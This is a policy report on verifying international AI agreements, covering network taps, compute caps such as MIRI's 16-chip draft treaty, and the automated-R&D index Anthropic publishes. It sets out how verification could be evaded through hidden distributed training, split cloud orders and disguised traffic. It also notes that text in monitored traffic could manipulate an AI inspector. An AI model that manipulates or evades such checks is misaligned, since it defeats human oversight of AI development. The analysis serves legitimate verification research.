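Keeping all the traffic is cheaper than it sounds. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second. Chatbot services can wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a year of output comes to:

2 × 10⁸ tokens per second × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, storing this would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate covers only the disks, without backup copies, servers or electricity. But it assumes very wasteful storage, and they think better data management could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

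The amount of other traffic is a larger unknown. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the volume of the model's answers, but what flows in and out of an AI data centre is still an open research question. The target is a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and can be installed in weeks or months.

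Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while the data centre in their example would need 320 billion, about 8,000 times as many. They expect specialised hardware to close the gap, since commercial taps already handle up to 400 billion bits a second. The German stock exchange uses 60 such taps in Frankfurt to record its network traffic for regulators. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

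Two hardware projects were under way in mid-2026. Amodo was building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that combines network taps with reruns, using a statistical test that tolerates small rounding differences. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. Most methods in this field lack this kind of evidence. Amodo's account of the two projects gives no results.

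### Which rules a total can settle

Cankaya doesn't expect verification of a model's total training FLOP, or of the split between training and inference, to be enough against covert AI development or use. The argument starts from a list of rules that the United States and China might agree on:

- Frontier models must reason in text that people can read.
- Developers must report their models during and after training.
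- Only approved models may run, even inside the company that made them.
- Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

A verifier can learn little about any of these from a total. Suppose a developer fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens to remove its safeguards. This would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the six-times rule, or 170 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of the compute Meta used to train the model, too little to show up in any total. Running the altered model would take the same compute as running the original.

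But other rules are about totals, and for those the argument is much weaker:

| Rule | Can a total settle it? | Can rechecked records settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, if the error is small enough | Yes, for monitored chips |
| No large training runs for a year | Mostly, though a disguised run might escape | Yes, for monitored chips |
| These chips do only inference | Partly | Yes |
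| Only approved models may run | No | Yes |
| A model must pass an evaluation before use | No | Yes, if the evaluation itself is sound |
| No training on certain kinds of data | No | Only with records of the training |
| No use for fraud | No | Partly, because someone has to judge the answers |

The third rule is problematic even when the training share is measured correctly. Chips that only run inference can generate the examples that another cluster uses to train a model, so a training share of zero wouldn't show that they contributed nothing to training.

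Even with individual records, a verifier would need judgement to decide whether an answer helped someone commit fraud. An AI model could inspect the traffic inside the sealed environment, but the traffic could contain text that someone wrote to manipulate the model.

Cankaya is right about the rules on the list, but that list includes neither a cap on training compute nor a pause. If a treaty contained only a cap or only a pause, the main problems with a total would be measurement error and hidden capacity, not a lack of detail. Individual records would still help with some of the error. For example, a rerun can show how fully a job occupied the chips, which would make it harder to pass off spare capacity as recomputation. Cankaya presents the case against totals as an expectation and asks readers whether recording every computation is too ambitious.

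### The case for coarse measures

Analysts already count chips and measure data centres from satellite images, while the tap exists only as a design and a simulation. If governments wanted a pause next year, they would have to start with these coarse measures. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that unilateral methods can show roughly what a rival is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, and make it harder for the rival to leave sites out of a declaration. It doesn't expect them to reliably reveal the details of what the rival's chips compute.

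Aggregate measures also put fewer secrets at risk. Under the tap design, an operator has to store its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement requires, which could attract thieves, and run its most valuable models next to a rival's computers. Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits from the sealed environment could matter. An hourly reading from a building's electricity meter poses no comparable risk.

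For early warning, a verifier only needs to notice that something large has begun. If a new site is many times larger than the agreement allows, it hardly matters that the estimate of its power is off by a factor of 1.4. The next step is harder, because the accused state will probably offer an innocent explanation, which someone then has to test through an inspection or by rechecking individual computations.

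Recording individual computations doesn't remove the need for coarse measures, because the taps cover only the data centres where someone has installed them. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from the scope of their design, and the working paper leaves them out too. A state with a secret data centre could leave every tap in place and pass every check. The verifier would have to look for that site with satellite images, chip registries, power records or informants. The tap design also depends on guards, cameras and sensors at every monitored site, and the working paper doesn't specify how to install all of this equipment securely.

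### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification, which they call layers:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Show the most about what a chip did | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chip |
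| Sensors such as power meters, with reruns of declared work | Can work with existing chips | Someone has to build trusted clusters and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to start | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May not need consent | Hard for third parties to check |

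They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect cheaters to be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement, not as a layer.

These judgements come from published research and 18 expert interviews, not from trials. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but that may be optimistic for taps and sensors. Both would probably rely on small trusted clusters to analyse the evidence, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both.

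*Verification for International AI Governance* rates families of agreements instead of individual methods. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Its rating for an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies changes only from "no" to "maybe" over that period. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify.

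The "no" for data centres applies to a demanding version of the problem. The report deliberately assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms rapidly reduce the compute they need, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Koopmanschap and Barten reached a more hopeful conclusion about monitored data centres partly because they set aside political and legal obstacles. A simple cap on large civilian training runs might therefore be verifiable sooner than the "no" suggests.

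The "yes" depends on the effort taking place. The report came out in July 2025. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government a year later, on 28 July 2026, to support work on tools for pacing AI development. If they still had to ask, the five years of effort may have barely begun.

### Checks built into chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms put the verification equipment in or near the chip. Some chips already have "confidential computing" features, which protect data while the chip processes it and can prove to an outsider which program is running. *Verification for International AI Governance* presents these features as one route to verification, since they are already on the market. New features would take several years to design, manufacture and spread through the world's stock of chips. Rivals would also struggle to prove that the new chips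 contained nothing else, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices, such as network taps, might take only months of focused work, according to the report.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists further open problems, including how to resist tampering by states, protect the owner's privacy and handle the variety of chips and networks in use. Location checks based on signal delay depend on a secret key that a smuggler might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead identify a chip by physical quirks of its hardware. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

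### Proofs instead of a sealed environment

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed environment, but they are still slow. One system takes about 13 minutes on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Processing those tokens would normally take the chip less than a second.

The verifier could ask for proofs of only a random sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that, in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce enough proofs each day to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result, if the computation needed per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has for smaller models. These proofs check a simplified version of the chip's arithmetic, so they don't reproduce the original calculation bit for bit.

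Proving a whole training run is much harder. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that it would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang think they could reduce the extra cost to 2–10%, or $2–10 million for a run like Llama 3.1 405B. The developer would commit to its data, starting parameters and model design before training, and record hashes of selected results at every step. Network taps would separately hash the messages between machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a run. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would repeat it on its own chips, and the proof would check only a sample of the arithmetic against the hashes.

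Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't built the system. They estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. Based on tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, they attribute most of the overhead to making training exactly repeatable. One common way of dividing a model among chips lost 64–89% of its communication speed under the repeatable settings, so it would need new software. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which are important at the frontier.

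The first use they propose is enforcing thresholds on training compute. The system would check individual steps to confirm a developer's declared FLOP total, which could make that total far more trustworthy than an estimate from power or chip-hours.

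## A proposed treaty limit of 16 chips, and training spread over many sites

A lower cap on training compute means that a verifier has to find and watch smaller groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest cap of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither currently has the political will for it.

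### What the draft would limit

The draft treaty has three main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

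Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups of chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

Many existing models exceed the cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models.

The limit on chips is meant to support the limits on compute. At 40% utilisation, the largest unregistered cluster would reach the monitoring threshold in:

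10²² ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

Reaching the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which shortens the two times to 7.3 days and two years. They conclude that using unregistered chips to break the ban would be possible but somewhat impractical.

However, a cluster of 16 chips, which nobody has to register, could break the limit on further training of existing models. On their assumptions, it would reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

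Three of the other plans also set numerical caps. They come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre, and Koopmanschap and Barten list their thresholds:

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
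| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

Miotti and colleagues would also ban speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (roughly 10,000 H100s), and Aguirre would ban speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (roughly 100,000). Analysts can usually find data centers of those sizes on satellite images if nobody hides them, since they seem to be able to find sites down to about 10 MW. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW, some 500 times less than 10 MW.

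Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. The treaty would have to rely on sales records, registers and informants for the smallest clusters.

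### Why the cap is so low

MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous AI. Developers can predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but not which abilities will come with that improvement. The proposed limit therefore starts below the current frontier. MIRI calls this a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins.

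Those methods keep improving. The usual estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, with a 95% interval from a little under twofold to about fivefold. MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster trend but gives no figure, so the tenfold rate below is only an illustration.

Slower progress is also possible, because the treaty would restrict research into better training methods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, consulted Scher and colleagues and assumed that some progress would continue anyway, at 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how long after a model's release 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to match it at each rate:

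| Model and its training compute (FLOP) | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) | 2.9 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | 9 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) | 15 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap 500 times below the largest known training run would allow a model as capable as that run's in less than six years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it would take less than three. Both estimates assume that improvements help small runs as much as large ones, which may not be true of all of them.

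Progress isn't steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump could make the cap obsolete with little warning.

The limit on chips would have to fall at the same rate to have the same effect. Starting from 16 H100s, it would drop below a single chip after two and a half years if it fell threefold a year, or after 14 months if it fell tenfold. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore argue for restricting research as well as hardware, but the treaty would then also depend on a research ban, which is probably harder to verify than the hardware limit.

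### Is 16 chips stricter than the risk requires?

One objection to the 16-chip limit is that it is stricter than necessary, because current frontier models haven't caused a catastrophe and small clusters would take decades or longer to match them. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to train a model that matches Grok 4. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms, 64 H100s would need about 50 years. On this view, a limit of 64 would be safe enough and would affect fewer universities and small companies.

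MIRI replies that the relevant amount of training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, not the 5 × 10²⁶ used to train Grok 4, and that violators would use 8-bit arithmetic. On those assumptions, a violator with 64 chips would break the ban in six months. MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, which is a reason not to treat the present frontier as a safe level.

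The objection also assumes that a tenfold improvement is a generous allowance. At a rate of threefold a year, an improvement that large takes only about two years. But if the research ban worked well, the case for 64 chips would be much stronger.

A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation argued from enforcement instead. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, which the reader thought possible, one H100 running at full speed could perform that much computation in little more than a day. Governments could not police that under any treaty, so the reader thought they should plan so that they don't need to. The same reasoning counts against putting much weight on the difference between 16 and 64 chips, since a cluster of 64 is also far too small to find from above.

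### Training over slow links

A limit on the size of each cluster restricts a training run only if clusters can't work together. For most of the history of large models they couldn't, because ordinary internet connections were too slow for clusters to exchange results after every iteration.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a family of methods that reduces communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model separately for many iterations. The sites then send each other a summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and start again from the result. They can also compress the summaries.

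In 2023 and 2024, researchers used such methods on models with up to about a billion parameters and cut communication around 500-fold. By 2026, the largest published run had trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, over the internet with about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Rahman, the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data, and the model matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, after training on much less text. Google researchers have since published a version of these methods that keeps training when some sites fail and lets different types of chip work together.

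Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the draft treaty would allow and a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Training over slow links has therefore been shown to work at or near the scale of the strictest cap, but not at the much larger scale of frontier models.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, in which a run is spread over several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors supplies the hardware. Policy debates often confuse the two. A regulator can at least look for a company responsible for a distributed run, but there may be nobody who could switch off the whole of a decentralised one.

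Training spread over many sites causes trouble for rules that define a cluster by its location or connection speed. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. The last condition makes a distributed run illegal however slow its links are. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, an inspector who found one small site would still have to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

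### How much a hidden distributed run would cost

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a well-funded developer could do with unregistered clusters and home-grade internet. It adjusts the amount of computation in two steps:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of distributed training

quality-adjusted compute = useful compute × penalty for a badly proportioned model

Efficiency falls mainly because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many different copies loses some of what each has learnt. It also falls because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient.

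| Useful compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

(The cheapest set-up for the first row slightly exceeds its target.) At the 10²⁵ level, training this way costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. A company would be unlikely to choose it if it had a legal alternative, but might if it faced a ban.

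Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as the current frontier. Both claims seem too strong. The results only go up to 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the caps proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The $3.8 billion run would be equivalent to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and roughly 4% of its estimate for Grok 4. Better algorithms would make the model stronger than GPT-4, but it would still be well behind a model that a frontier developer trained with the same algorithms.

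The results for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ are easier to believe because they are much closer to what people have done. But Rahman took the efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, and had to extrapolate to as many as 250 times more copies. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text.

Another assumption is that a violator would be willing to train for about two years. It comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting, since a run that drags on will lose to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money:

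longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. At today's multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the formula gives four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes multiples of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which give 740 days. A treaty that slows progress therefore gives violators more reason to be patient. But they would have to stay hidden for longer, and the simulated runs pass the thresholds even at six months.

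### A limit on memory, and people who talk

MIRI has already amended the draft so that a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the old definition a small site could hold a much larger model than the drafters had expected. The amendment cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

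Rahman estimates that a violator would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would pay roughly 50% more to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. In its earlier summary, MIRI said the cost would nearly double. The amendment does little to protect the treaty's own cap, because the cheapest simulated way to pass 10²⁴ FLOP already stays within the memory limit.

Rahman rates the memory limit alongside other countermeasures:

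| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the reasons behind them are mostly sound. Capping internet speeds would slow the internet for everyone else, and monitoring traffic would reveal little because most traffic is encrypted and a site needs no more bandwidth than a household. By contrast, a registry would hinder distributed training more than ordinary training, because distributed training is less efficient and needs extra chips to compensate.

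A registry would work better with a higher cap. About 40 H100s running for two years at 40% utilisation perform 10²⁴ FLOP, even without 8-bit arithmetic. That is less than one in a million of the H100-equivalents that may exist by the end of 2026, and no registry is likely to be complete enough to rule out so small a gap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need at least a hundred times as many chips, and far more in Rahman's simulation. Buying that many unnoticed would be much harder.

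Using more sites also means that more people buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might talk. Rahman suggests copying the American programme that rewards people for reporting securities fraud with 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Such rewards are less likely to draw reports from people working on a secret project for their own government.

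Once inspectors find one site, its records may lead them to others. Visiting the suspected sites at the same time would work better than visiting them one at a time, because the newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A verifier could slow the links between groups of chips inside declared data centres, as Scher and Thiergart suggest in their scheme to account for chip-hours. Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 and called each group a "fixed set".

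*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more traffic training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each copy of the model sends about 1.3 terabytes per iteration, or over 100 billion bytes a second if an iteration takes around ten seconds. A group of 72 chips running the finished model produces about 720,000 tokens a second, or 1.4 million bytes, which is nearly 100,000 times less.

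They then tested the idea on two machines with two A100 chips each:

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 billion bytes a second |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 million |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700,000 |
| Generating text | About 10,000 |

A limit of one million bytes a second separated training from inference in every case. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still stood out.

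If the network enforces the bandwidth limit, it slows the exchange of data between groups as well as raising an alarm. At one million bytes a second, two groups training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need about 15 days for a single uncompressed exchange. Compression would shorten that a great deal, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried only a basic version of DiLoCo. They don't know whether a dangerous run could manage with much less traffic. Their estimate of 1.4 million bytes a second for 72 busy chips is above the limit they used, so a real limit would have to vary with the size of the group.

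Reinforcement learning is a larger worry because it is mostly inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin left it for future work. Loading a model onto the chips also breaks the limit, so honest operators would need an exception for that.

Their monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivially spoofable. They think a team could install it in a few weeks, so it might suit a company that wants to reassure a regulator, but a rival state would want a physical device on the cables. Rahman suggests that chips with built-in fixed sets could also stop distributed training outside declared sites. Current chips lack this feature, and it would have to block slow links as well as fast ones.

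### Splitting a run among cloud providers

A developer without its own chips could rent them from several cloud companies and keep each order below the level that triggers a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid money-laundering rules. They argue that cloud companies could detect it with data they mostly already have, such as how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much data went in and out.

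Their method has two stages:

1. Each provider flags any job that exceeds a set level of total computation, computing speed or traffic between machines. The level for total computation is well below the legal limit, for example 10²⁴ operations if the law's threshold is 10²⁶.
2. A central body adds up each customer's flagged jobs across all providers. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the sum exceeds the legal limit, inspectors investigate.

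They argue that disguising the jobs wouldn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. They accept extra false alarms as a tradeoff. They aim to slow evasion rather than rule it out, so that the model would take three years or more to train and be out of date by then.

Seferis and Fist identified one way the method could fail. A developer might train a model with almost no communication, for example by training its parts separately and combining them at the end. They considered this unproven at the frontier, and thought that even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave a visible, regular pattern. They ran no experiments of their own, but their view was reasonable given others' experiments with models of up to a billion parameters. However, Covenant-72B is over 70 times larger, and Rahman thinks operators could disguise the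 pattern without impairing training.

The method also depends on recognizing when two seemingly separate customers are the same one. Providers already check names and payment details, but chip smugglers have repeatedly used front companies that looked like ordinary businesses. Sharing the reports between providers and across borders would need new laws or voluntary agreements.

The plan still looks workable for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because fewer than ten cloud companies could host such a run and each piece would be large. MIRI's cap would remove both advantages. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 325 H100s for 90 days, which many smaller cloud companies could supply. Keeping the same hundredfold margin would mean flagging every job above 10²² FLOP, or about 7,000 H100-hours, which many ordinary customers use.

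## The share of AI research done by AI

AI systems now do some of the work of improving training methods, so a compute cap could become less effective sooner than past trends suggest. If AI doubled the usual pace of improvement, the threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 in 2.8 years instead of 5.7. The resulting models might be better at research, so progress could keep speeding up.

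Anyone negotiating a slowdown would want to know how much AI research is already done by AI. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that "pacing" AI development could mean many different policies, so negotiators would also have to choose which number to limit. They could choose the share of AI research done by AI, but so far only the AI companies measure it.

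### How Anthropic's index works

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
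3. Claude, Anthropic's own model, investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. A separate Claude grader gave each a level on a scale that Epoch AI had developed.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

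Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The 26% figure depends partly on the weight given to each category. If Claude led a quarter of the categories, but those categories took up a tenth of the staff's time, its share would be 25% by category and 10% by time. An outsider would need the weights as well as the ratings to interpret the total.

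It also depends on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4, because most of the work is at AL3. If the grader mistook one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 and one in ten AL4 tasks for AL3, a reported 26% would correspond to a true share of about 21%. Using Claude to grade Claude adds the risk that both make the same mistakes.

Comparisons over time have another weakness. The task list comes from July 2026, but Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measures like this because having AI changes what work a company does. If cheap agents let staff run thousands of small experiments that nobody would have run before, AI's share rises even if AI has taken over none of the work people used to do.

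### Why the published shares don't add up

AI companies also publish figures for how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic put its share at more than 80% in May 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Google's share has probably risen since.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to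 have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| Claim | What the company counts | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26% | Tasks in developing models | Claude does most of the task and a person supervises |
| Anthropic, over 80% | Code merged into its software | Claude wrote it |
| Google, over 25% (2024) | New code across the company | AI generated it and engineers accepted it |
| OpenAI, "research intern" | Nothing; it is a level of ability | The system can do certain tasks lasting days |

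A researcher might spend a week designing an experiment and then have Claude write every line of the code. All of the code would count as Claude's, but the task could still rate AL3 or lower. Google's figure also covers products that have little to do with AI research. So Anthropic's 80% doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead of Google, and none of these figures can be converted into another.

An increase in code output doesn't speed up research by the same factor. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar argument in a personal capacity. If programmers used to spend half of each day on other work that has to keep pace with the code, even instant coding could at most double their output.

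### From a share of work to a speed

For a slowdown agreement, the speed of progress matters more than who does the work, but it can't be calculated from the index. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also speeds up the work it doesn't lead, and the work it does lead still takes time, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

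METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed of progress directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and they estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

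METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes roughly 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. But the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Overall progress combines growth in training compute with better methods. If compute grows at the same rate as before, the methods have to make up the whole difference:

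required speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth rate of compute ÷ growth rate of methods)

With growth rates measured in logarithms, this gives 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as methods and 3 if the rates were equal. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Better methods need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of Cotra's figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate of the labour speedup needed today is tenfold.

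In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain, though METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic had earlier suggested that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a fortyfold uplift, but guesses that fivefold would be enough. Even a verifier who knew exactly how productive the researchers were would therefore be unsure how fast the models were improving.

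The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

### What an outsider could check

The most direct check on the 26% would be to re-rate a random sample of tasks. If human reviewers rated *n* tasks, each counting equally, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about:

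1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ *n*)

For 300 tasks, this is 5 percentage points, which is enough to expose a true share of 13% but not one of 23%. The reviewers should draw the sample from the original records, since a company could leave awkward tasks off its list, but they would still miss work that nobody recorded.

Outside review can find real problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of the automation index.

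The share would be harder to audit if a treaty limited it. A researcher could split one long instruction to Claude into five short ones, which might move a task from AL4 to AL3 even though Claude did no less of the work.

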